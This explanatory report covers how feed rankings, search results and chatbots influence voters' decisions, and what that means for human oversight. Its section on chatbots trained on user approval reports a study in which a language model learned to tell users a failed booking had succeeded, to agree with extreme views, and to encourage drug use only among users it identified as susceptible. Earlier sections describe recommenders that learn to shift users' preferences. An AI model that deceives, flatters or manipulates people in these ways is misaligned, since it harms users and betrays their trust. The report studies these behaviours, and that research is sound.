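# How Algorithms Influence Elections and Human Decisions, and What That Means for Human Oversight

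## How ranking systems and chatbots come between people and their choices

Software selects much of what people read before they vote, shop or make a judgement at work. Social media platforms, video sites and online shops use ranking systems, programs that choose and order the items a person sees. Search engines rank web pages in response to a query, and chatbots such as ChatGPT write their own answers. Researchers in political science, economics and computer science have tried to measure how much this selection changes people's decisions. Elections are a natural test because they have a set date and a public count, and their results affect people who never used the software.

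A few weeks before the midterm elections of November 2026, a hypothetical voter in the United States opens X, formerly Twitter, and scrolls through its "For You" timeline. Without any request from her, the software selects a few dozen posts from more than a thousand candidates, including an angry one about a ballot measure in her state. She types the measure's name into a search engine, which ranks pages on the topic she has chosen. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, while a search term constrains the results fairly tightly. Still unsure, she asks a chatbot how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who did this, and a news report from the same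 month, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), indicates how common it was to use chatbots for election information more generally. The chatbot gives her a single written answer instead of a list of pages, so it determines which arguments she reads and which are left out, though she can ask follow-up questions.

The Shorenstein Center's *Where People Saw Voting Information for the 2026 Elections* (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of 2,462 US adults in the nine weeks before the election and looked for terms about how and where to vote. Most people who came across such terms had not searched for them. Nearly one in four voting-related searches were followed within five minutes by a visit to a government page with voting information. For encounters on social media, on news sites and in chatbots, the rate was about 1% or less for each. Part of that gap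 must come from the people themselves, since someone who searches for a polling place already wants an official answer. The data also exclude phones and apps.

### How an engagement-based feed works

Most large social platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, measurable behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Narayanan attributes this to what companies can measure. A company may want contented users who return for years, but it has no good way to measure how much one post at one moment contributes to that. It can immediately record whether the user liked the post or scrolled on. The details are easiest to see at X, which has published large parts of its code, first in March 2023 and most recently in August 2026.

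Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so the system first runs a quick, rough search for candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version shortlisted roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the figure at about 1,700 in the 2025 code. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to reply to each candidate, repost it, like it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, counts about sixty such predictions per post in the 2026 version. The predictions are based mainly on records of how similar users responded to similar posts.

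The software next turns these predictions into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight of that action. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, Li and Gao note, it published a reply weight of 5.0. Suppose three posts compete for the top of the voter's feed, with these invented probabilities, and only the reply weight changes:

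| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's guide to the ballot measure | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.140 |
| A candidate's attack on an opponent | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.735 | 0.310 |
| A friend's wedding photo | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.605 | 0.350 |

With the older weight, the attack ranks first because the voter is more likely to reply to it, even if only to disagree. With the newer weight, the photo ranks first. The guide ranks last both times, and no term in the sum measures whether a post is true. The example leaves out other terms that can affect the ranking. The 2026 weights also credit predicted viewing time, which would help the guide if the voter were likely to linger over it, and subtract 234 times the probability that she will report the post. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would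 lower the attack's score by 0.234 and put it below the guide. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of other people's actions, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains.

The change of weights may have mattered less in practice than the table suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, then switched to the new weights. The order of posts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995), and the exposure gap between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sites stayed statistically the same. They attribute this to adding up the scores for each predicted action, which lets any action substitute for another at a fixed rate. Many predicted likes and reposts can therefore make up for a lack of replies, and low-credibility posts get more of their engagement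 from these one-click reactions. When Li and Gao scaled down the scores of posts with few predicted replies and quotes, the low-credibility share of exposure fell by about 8% at a strict setting. That figure comes from simulated users, and the method treats replies as a sign of thought, although people also reply in anger.

Besides scoring posts, the system filters out those that are too old, that the user has already seen or that other software has flagged as unsafe. In the 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system adds advertisements last.

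A user's response to a ranking becomes training data. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes this cycle. LinkedIn's existing ranking model started from three weeks of feed data and then trained further every day. Each post on a member's screen was an example, and the member's action was the label. A post that nobody saw yielded no example. The model therefore learns about a user from her choices among items that earlier rankings showed her. This is why theorists ask whether such a system could gain, over many rounds, by changing its users.

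Published code shows only part of how a ranking system affects people. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release added the signal weights and a ranker that outsiders can run, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code. Understanding how users and the algorithm affect each other takes research and experiments, as Narayanan wrote of the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

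### What a system can change

A ranking system directly affects only what a person sees. It can change what she believes, wants or does only through what it shows her, and it may not change them at all. After a week of posts about crime, for example, a voter may come to believe that crime has risen. Or her beliefs about crime may stay the same while her priorities change, so that she cares more about crime than about schools. Either change might alter her vote, but neither has to. An audit that finds more angry posts in a feed is evidence of what people were exposed to, but separate evidence is needed to show that the posts changed votes.

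Wants are the hardest of these to observe, because platforms infer them from behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, then compared each user's For You feed with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. People respond to what provokes them, and the software counts the response as interest. This is good evidence of a gap between what people value and what they react to, but it is not evidence that the feed changed anyone's values. To show that a system changed what people want, which is called a preference shift, researchers would need to measure those wants before and after people used it.

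In a poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds, which put the newest posts first, to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. People who enjoy algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may lead people to prefer them, and the poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

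For elections, researchers also separate attitudes, turnout and vote choice. Attitudes are opinions about parties, candidates and issues. They include affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters relative to one's own. Turnout is whether a person votes, and vote choice is whom she votes for. Suppose two candidates have 10,000 supporters each, and 60% of each group votes. If reminders reach only one side and raise its turnout to 61%, that side wins by 100 votes although nobody has changed their mind. A voter can also come to dislike the other party much more and still vote the same way.

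### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A chatbot informs a voter when it tells her what time her polling place closes. It persuades her when it openly argues for a candidate, with reasons she can weigh and reject. It manipulates her when it bypasses or exploits her judgement, for instance by playing on a fear she does not notice.

Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the definitions along four lines: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It can have intent, in their sense, without having a mind, as long as its behaviour can be understood as planning how an influence will serve its objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change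 them. People cannot consent to an influence they do not notice, and they may fail to resist it. Harm is more contentious. When a government makes organ donation the default, registrations rise, largely because people seldom change defaults. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others hold that bypassing a person's deliberation harms her whatever the result.

Feeds fit these definitions awkwardly. A feed can consist entirely of true posts and still mislead by omission, and the user never sees the posts that were left out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many systems may already count as covert because people do not understand how they work. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent could reply that most of this is a by-product of predicting clicks. Measuring people's opinions will not settle whether a feed manipulates them, because correcting a false belief and deceiving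 someone can move an opinion scale by the same amount.

### How researchers measure an effect

People who consult a chatbot about an election differ in age, interest in politics and much else from people who do not. Comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the chatbot's effect. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the chatbot, or a chronological feed, at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average.

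A rise in support from 40% to 44% is 4 percentage points, though it might appear in a press release as a 10% increase. For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. On a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100 and has a standard deviation of 20, a shift of 2 degrees is 0.1 standard deviations. This makes results from different scales comparable, but it does not convert them into a number of votes.

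Participants in experiments do not always follow their assignments. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed and only 600 keep it switched on. If the feed moves those 600 by 5 points and does not affect the others, the average effect over all 1,000 is 3 points. This average, called the intention-to-treat effect, keeps the comparison fair because people who drop out are seldom typical, but here it understates the feed's effect on people who use it.

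Every estimate also has a margin of error, so a "null result" does not always mean that nothing happened. For example, an estimated effect of 1 percentage point with a range from −2 to 4 is compatible with no effect and with one that would swing a close race.

### How large the influence is

People who think these systems can decide elections point out that some races are won by a fraction of a percentage point. A dominant platform reaches a large share of the electorate, and its ranking can push all of those people the same way at once, without any opponent being able to see or answer it.

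Sceptics point to field experiments such as one on Facebook, cited in Li and Gao's literature review, in which researchers reduced like-minded content in people's feeds and found no measurable change in their attitudes. Many voters have settled loyalties and also hear from relatives, television and the campaigns, so an effect that looks large in a laboratory, where one search page is the only source, may be small outside it. Both sides could be partly right, because a small average effect can still change the result of a close election.

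Narayanan considers recommendation algorithms imprecise about individuals, because users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of what the algorithm recommends, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. He thinks the algorithms are most powerful in the aggregate and through the way people adapt to them. American politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. If he is right, an experiment that changes one person's feed for a few weeks will miss much of the effect, since the politicians and newspapers in that feed have already adapted, and the comparison group reads them too. The weakness of this view is that it is very hard to test, because researchers cannot observe the same country without the algorithms.

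### The human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor confirms a diagnosis that software suggested, or a bank employee approves a loan refusal. This keeps someone answerable for the decision and gives them a chance to catch mistakes.

A reviewer is likely to catch fewer of a machine's mistakes if she relies on the same machine for her knowledge of each case. Suppose the machine errs in 10 cases out of 100, and a reviewer working from her own knowledge catches 8 of those errors. If she instead learns about each case from the machine's summary of the file or its ranking of the evidence, she will tend to share its mistakes. If she then catches only 2 errors, she approves the other 8. Even when she has facts of her own, she can miss more errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a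 machine's recommendation when other evidence should prompt doubt.

The safeguard therefore depends on the reviewer's judgement being her own, based on evidence the machine did not select and goals it did not shape. Elections depend on a similar independence in voters, who judge the record of the people governing them, including those who would regulate the platforms. The voter with the ballot measure formed her view from a feed, a search page and a chatbot. Whether that undermines her judgement depends on how, and how strongly, such systems influence people.

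## Models of why a system may gain by changing its users

A ranking system can get more clicks by better predicting what a user likes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that it can also get more by changing the user. In his account of social media, quoted in the New Statesman, designers expected their algorithms to show people more of what they already liked, but the software learned to raise its reward "by making the user more predictable". On this account, people with extreme preferences click more reliably, so software rewarded for clicks would gain by making people more extreme, even if no engineer intended it.

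The argument depends on how far ahead the software looks. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, describes the problem with four quantities:

- sₜ is the user's state on day t, such as her interests, beliefs and mood.
- aₜ is the system's action, meaning the posts it shows her.
- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the transition: how likely each state is tomorrow, given her state and her feed today.
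- rₜ is the reward, here the number of clicks.

A system that plans over H days chooses its actions to maximize the expected cumulative reward:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

The system may gain by giving up clicks now if posts affect the user's state. If they had no effect, planning would bring no benefit, because the best feed for each day would be the one with the most clicks that day.

Suppose a varied feed gets 0.5 clicks a day for ten days, or 5 in all. A second feed sticks to one theme. It gets only 0.3 clicks a day for the first three days, but it shifts the user's taste towards the theme and then gets 0.8 a day for the other seven, for a total of 0.9 + 5.6 = 6.5. A system that maximises clicks over one day picks the varied feed, while one that maximises clicks over all ten days picks the second. The feeds tie at five days, so a system gains by changing the user if it plans six or more days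 ahead. Many systems also discount later rewards. If each day counts for less than about 76% of the day before, the varied feed wins even over ten days.

The sum does not measure whether the user is glad her tastes changed, so it could be the same whether she has discovered gardening or come to fear her neighbours.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally define Russell's worry. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The software has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A user's real interests therefore affect clicks even though the software never observes them. Recommendations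 can also change those interests, and so affect later clicks.

User tampering is "learnable" if an algorithm could raise its expected reward by influencing users' preferences. The algorithm "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences. Neither definition requires a claim about the algorithm's intent.

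To see whether an algorithm would exploit the opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained one on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. Drawing on research about polarization, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that an article from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%.

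With left-wing users, the algorithm spent about the first quarter of the session testing their responses. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles to these users, who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist user the kind of articles they already liked, because the assumed effect offered no gain in that case.

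A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then favoured whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Tampering therefore gained few extra clicks in this simulation, yet repeated training kept producing it. A company might lose little by preventing tampering, but it could not assume that tampering would not arise just because the gain was small.

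### Short-sighted systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that making a system short-sighted can fail to prevent it from changing its users. Such a system maximizes only the next click, so it is not meant to gain from what users will want next week. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. On a news site, for example, readers' interests may change, or some readers may leave. If inflammatory articles drive moderates away, the software's predictions can improve because the remaining readers are more alike. A short-sighted learner does not take that later benefit into account, so the incentive exists but stays hidden from it.

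Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a "patient" action lowers the reward now and raises it in the next round. Basic short-sighted learners almost never chose it. They then added population-based training, a procedure that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, ranked by their reward in the last round before each replacement. Learners that usually chose the patient action were often collecting its delayed benefit in that round, so the procedure copied them, and patient behaviour spread even though each learner still maximized only its immediate reward.

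In a simulated news feed, the same procedure made predictions more accurate and made users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news feed.

Human managers could have the same effect as population-based training. If a company runs two versions of a feed for three months and keeps the one that ends with more clicks, it selects for any change in users that built up over those months and increased clicks, even if neither version plans ahead.

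A system can also change people when nothing in its training or selection rewards the change. Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect what they forecast. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky and charges her more interest makes her more likely to default.

A feed can work in the same way. Suppose it estimates the probability f that a user will click on a political post, then makes politics that share of what she sees. Her probability of clicking would be 0.2 if she saw no political posts, and exposure raises it to p = 0.2 + 0.5f. The first estimate is 0.2, which raises her probability to 0.3. Retraining updates the estimate to 0.3, which raises her probability to 0.35, and the process settles at 0.4. Each retraining only fits the latest data. An accuracy check would find no error in the final estimate, even though the feed has doubled her probability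 of clicking.

In this example, software that took account of its own influence would instead show her no politics at all, because rare clicks are easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.2 + 0.1f, which is 0.24 at the settled point and 0.20 if f is zero.

Loops like this are plausible on real platforms, since experiments on X have found that its feed changes whom people follow. People who post also adapt to the feed, so the combined result can be one nobody chose. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan compares platforms to road networks, where adding a road can slow traffic overall.

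### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

If both far-sighted and short-sighted systems can change users, a company would need to know how a new system will change them before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this. It represents a user's preferences on day t as a list of numbers uₜ and each item as a list xₜ. The item's value to the user is xₜ·uₜ, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

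Preferences can't be observed directly, so the method infers them from choices. A neural network takes the record of what the system offered a user and what she picked, and estimates her preferences at the next step. The method then predicts her choice from those preferences by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people actually made. To test a new system, researchers let it make an offer, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the record and repeat.

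The next step is to decide which changes are a cause for concern. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good preferences. They name some "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and measure how far the user departs from them. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the way her preferences would develop under a random feed, which stands in for life without a recommender. The distance from a baseline is

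D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where E is an average over the possible outcomes. D is large if the user now likes the items she chooses but would have disliked them had her preferences followed the baseline. During training, the penalized system earns credit for the value of each item to three versions of the user: the person she has become, the person she was at the start and the person a random feed would have produced.

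The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they held certain preferences. The table gives the average score over a session when the researchers knew the users' true preferences. The sums shown differ slightly from the totals of the entries because of rounding.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
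|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted system got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one narrow region. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system pushed users the same way, though less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, but it cut the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

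The method also worked when training used the estimated users instead of the true ones. The sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network overestimated the score of the unpenalized far-sighted system, at 8.91 when the true score was 6.33, but its estimates still ranked the systems correctly.

The baselines are the weakest part of the proposal. A system that held people to their initial preferences would count learning as harm. A random feed isn't neutral either, because it reflects what is in the catalogue, so a catalogue that is mostly gossip would produce a feed that is mostly gossip. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they present it as a warning that calls for a closer look.

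### When people click on what they would rather avoid

So far, a click has counted as evidence of what the user wants at that moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

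In their model, an impulsive side and a reflective side of the user share control. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries her on to the next one. If it does not, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side remains interested after each item with probability q. Items are worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and W is the value of whatever else she could be doing. The expected number of items in a session, T, and their net value to her, S, are:

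T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. If S would be negative, she does not open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
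| Items that stay worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Items that are harder to resist | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Items that are harder still to resist | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tracks only session length would judge the second and third rows equally successful. If it kept making items harder to resist, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem in their model comes from treating behaviour as preference, and giving up profit would not solve it. To avoid the problem, a platform needs other evidence, such as what users say they want, which audits have found differs from what they engage with.

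If people use apps more than they would choose in advance, they should want a way to limit their use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this on about 2,000 American adults by recording their phone use. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which users usually could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Time on social media and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

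In a separate random assignment, participants received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Using the apps today therefore seems to increase demand for them tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this change in the user's state out of their model.

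Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This average depends on the assumptions of their economic model, and individuals differ widely. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the excess below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. They add that people can overuse an app and still get a good deal of value from it. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and surveys guided them through setting their limits. The experiment supports the idea that people's behaviour can differ from their considered preferences, but it did not vary the ranking of posts, so it does not show how much of the overuse is due to algorithms.

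### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues warned that such training, without other constraints, probably creates an incentive to win approval by any means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had a small language model, which its developer had already trained to be safe, talk to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. They trained the first model towards the highly rated replies and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

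Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one scenario, the user asks for a booking and the booking tool fails without her seeing it. Replies that mentioned the error tended to get poor ratings, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In political conversations, the model already tended to agree with the user before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views.

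In therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning that these users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognize them from details of their background, without needing a description of them as gullible. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

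The remedies tested worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario it replaced the lies with attempts to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

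All the users were simulated, and most of the behaviour the model learned exploited weaknesses they already had. In one other scenario, the model changed what users did next by leaving out the risks of something they were considering, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the manipulation did not depend on long-term planning.

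Later work suggests that the training setup is realistic. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. It also shows that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information to all of a model's users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and decisions change, which matters because a model can try to manipulate someone and fail. These experiments do not test whether training on user feedback produced the tactics.

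### Objections and the appeal to meta-preferences

In every feed simulation described here, researchers wrote the rule for how content changes people. The results show what an algorithm would do if people responded that way, but they are not evidence that people do. In *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, a talk at Cambridge, Carroll (2023) treated two questions as open: whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people, and whether real systems act on the incentive to do so.

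Real systems may also plan over too short a period to gain by changing their users. X's published code scores a post by the viewer's predicted reactions to that post, like the system that looks one day ahead. Even a system that planned further ahead would have to detect the small effect of one week's posts on clicks months later, among all the other influences on the user. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, and Carroll's 2022 paper cites work by YouTube and Meta. Neither paper establishes how far ahead the deployed systems plan. A short horizon would weaken Russell's argument about incentives, but it would not rule out the loops that need no incentive.

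A philosophical objection is that nobody can say which preferences are a person's true ones. Kleinberg and colleagues assume they are the ones people hold on reflection, yet someone might plan to read economics every evening and be happier watching football. People's tastes also change all the time through friends, school and work, and most of those changes need no remedy.

One reply is that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, called meta-preferences. A voter may be glad that a good argument changed her mind about immigration, but resent the same change if a month of alarming videos caused it. We then only need to ask whether she endorses how she came to her view, not which view is truly hers. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar ideal of natural change, in which a user can see all the available content and fully control how her preferences develop. This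 fits with Krueger and colleagues' point that software with no incentive to change people's preferences would still let good arguments change them, while software with an incentive to preserve those preferences might keep such arguments away. The time limits in the phone experiment show that people can act on their meta-preferences when they have the means.

A feed can also shape meta-preferences. If it teaches someone to distrust every newspaper, she may sincerely approve of how she learned to do so. Asking for her approval beforehand avoids that problem, but she would be deciding before she had heard the arguments. A designer could require her approval both before and after, but people would not approve in advance of many changes they come to value, such as losing or finding a faith.

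## Controlled experiments on search results, recommendations and writing suggestions

Simulations have to assume how people respond to what software shows them, but experiments can measure it. Researchers can build a copy of a search engine or a writing tool, randomly assign people to different versions, and ask for their opinions before and after they use it. The best-known of these experiments are about search rankings. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California, and his colleague Ronald Robertson published them in 2015 as *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

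### The search engine manipulation effect

Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. In the first four, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010. Few participants knew anything about either candidate. They read short biographies, rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for. Then they spent up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results on five pages, before answering the same questions again.

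Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. People mostly clicked on results near the top, as they do on real search engines, so the order largely determined which candidate their reading favoured. In three of these experiments the researchers also masked the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to third or fourth place.

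The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 national election, with people who had not yet voted. The rankings favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group.

Epstein and Robertson measured the result with what they call vote manipulation power, or VMP. If x people in the biased groups supported the favoured candidate before the search and x′ did so afterwards, then

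VMP = (x′ − x) / x

The VMP is the relative increase in supporters, not the increase in percentage points. If 50 out of 100 people support a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the VMP is 20%, although support has risen by only 10 percentage points. The table gives both figures for the five experiments.

| Experiment | People shown a biased ranking | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before and after | VMP | Percentage points | Showed no awareness of bias |
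|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31, 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30, 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30, 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
| All US states, stronger mask | 1,400 | 701, 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 728, 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

In the national US experiment, the control group also moved towards Gillard, by about 6 points, perhaps because the pages made a better case for her. Relative to the control group, each biased ranking gained its candidate 18 or 19 points, a large effect for a search that lasted about five minutes on average.

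The effect in India was much smaller. A favourable ranking raised support by 2.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the candidate. Modi, for example, gained 32 supporters among the 753 people whose ranking favoured him and lost 17 in each of the other two groups.

Epstein and Robertson argued that a search company could easily reach a VMP of 20% in a real election by tailoring its rankings to receptive voters. Their experiment in India reached 19.8% only after they excluded 56 people who had moved against the ranking. Some people change their minds for unrelated reasons, in both directions, so excluding only those who moved against the ranking inflates the result. Epstein often cites a figure of 80%, which comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the national US experiment. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that researchers who check enough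 small subgroups will find a very high number in one of them by chance.

Zweig also objects that the VMP adds up the gains of all the candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. But it also adds up the candidates' initial supporters, so it is closer to an average than a total. Her criticism of how the paper interprets the VMP is stronger, because the paper calls it the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, but in a two-candidate race the true proportion is about half as large.

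The error does less damage than one might expect to the paper's formula for the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those online voters who are undecided. Among 100,000 voters, if 80% are online and 10% of those are undecided, 8,000 people can be influenced, 4,000 on each side. A VMP of 25% moves 1,000 of them from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by 2,000 votes, or 2%, matching the formula. The assumptions that are harder to defend are that all 8,000 people see the biased results and that those who switch do not switch back before election day.

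### Warnings and awareness

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in the days before the British election of May 2015, using pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The 3,600 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were in 39 countries, but 86% were in the United States. Among those shown no warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%.

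Some participants saw a banner that named the candidate their results favoured, which cut the VMP to 22.1%. For others, the researchers added a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, and the VMP fell to 13.8%. People who saw the labels looked further down the list, especially at the 16th result, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect completely. That would be hard to apply to search in general, because people use search engines to get the best results first.

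To measure who had noticed the bias, the researchers asked people whether anything about the results had bothered them, then searched their comments for words such as "biased" or "slanted". They didn't ask about bias directly because a leading question would produce false positives. By this measure, 8.1% of people noticed the bias without a warning, and only 21.5% noticed it when a banner above their results announced it. Some may have ignored the banner, and others may have read it without being bothered. The measure therefore probably misses many people who noticed the bias, and the finding that 99.5% of the Indian participants were unaware of it is weaker than it looks. Epstein and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound.

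Noticing the bias did not reliably protect people. Without a warning, the VMP was 67.9% for people who noticed the bias and 36.8% for those who did not. One explanation is that people trust search engines enough to take a one-sided ranking as a sign that the favored candidate is better. With the warning banner, people who noticed shifted slightly less than those who did not. The researchers did not assign awareness at random, so people who noticed may have differed in other ways.

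### Other topics and the role of order

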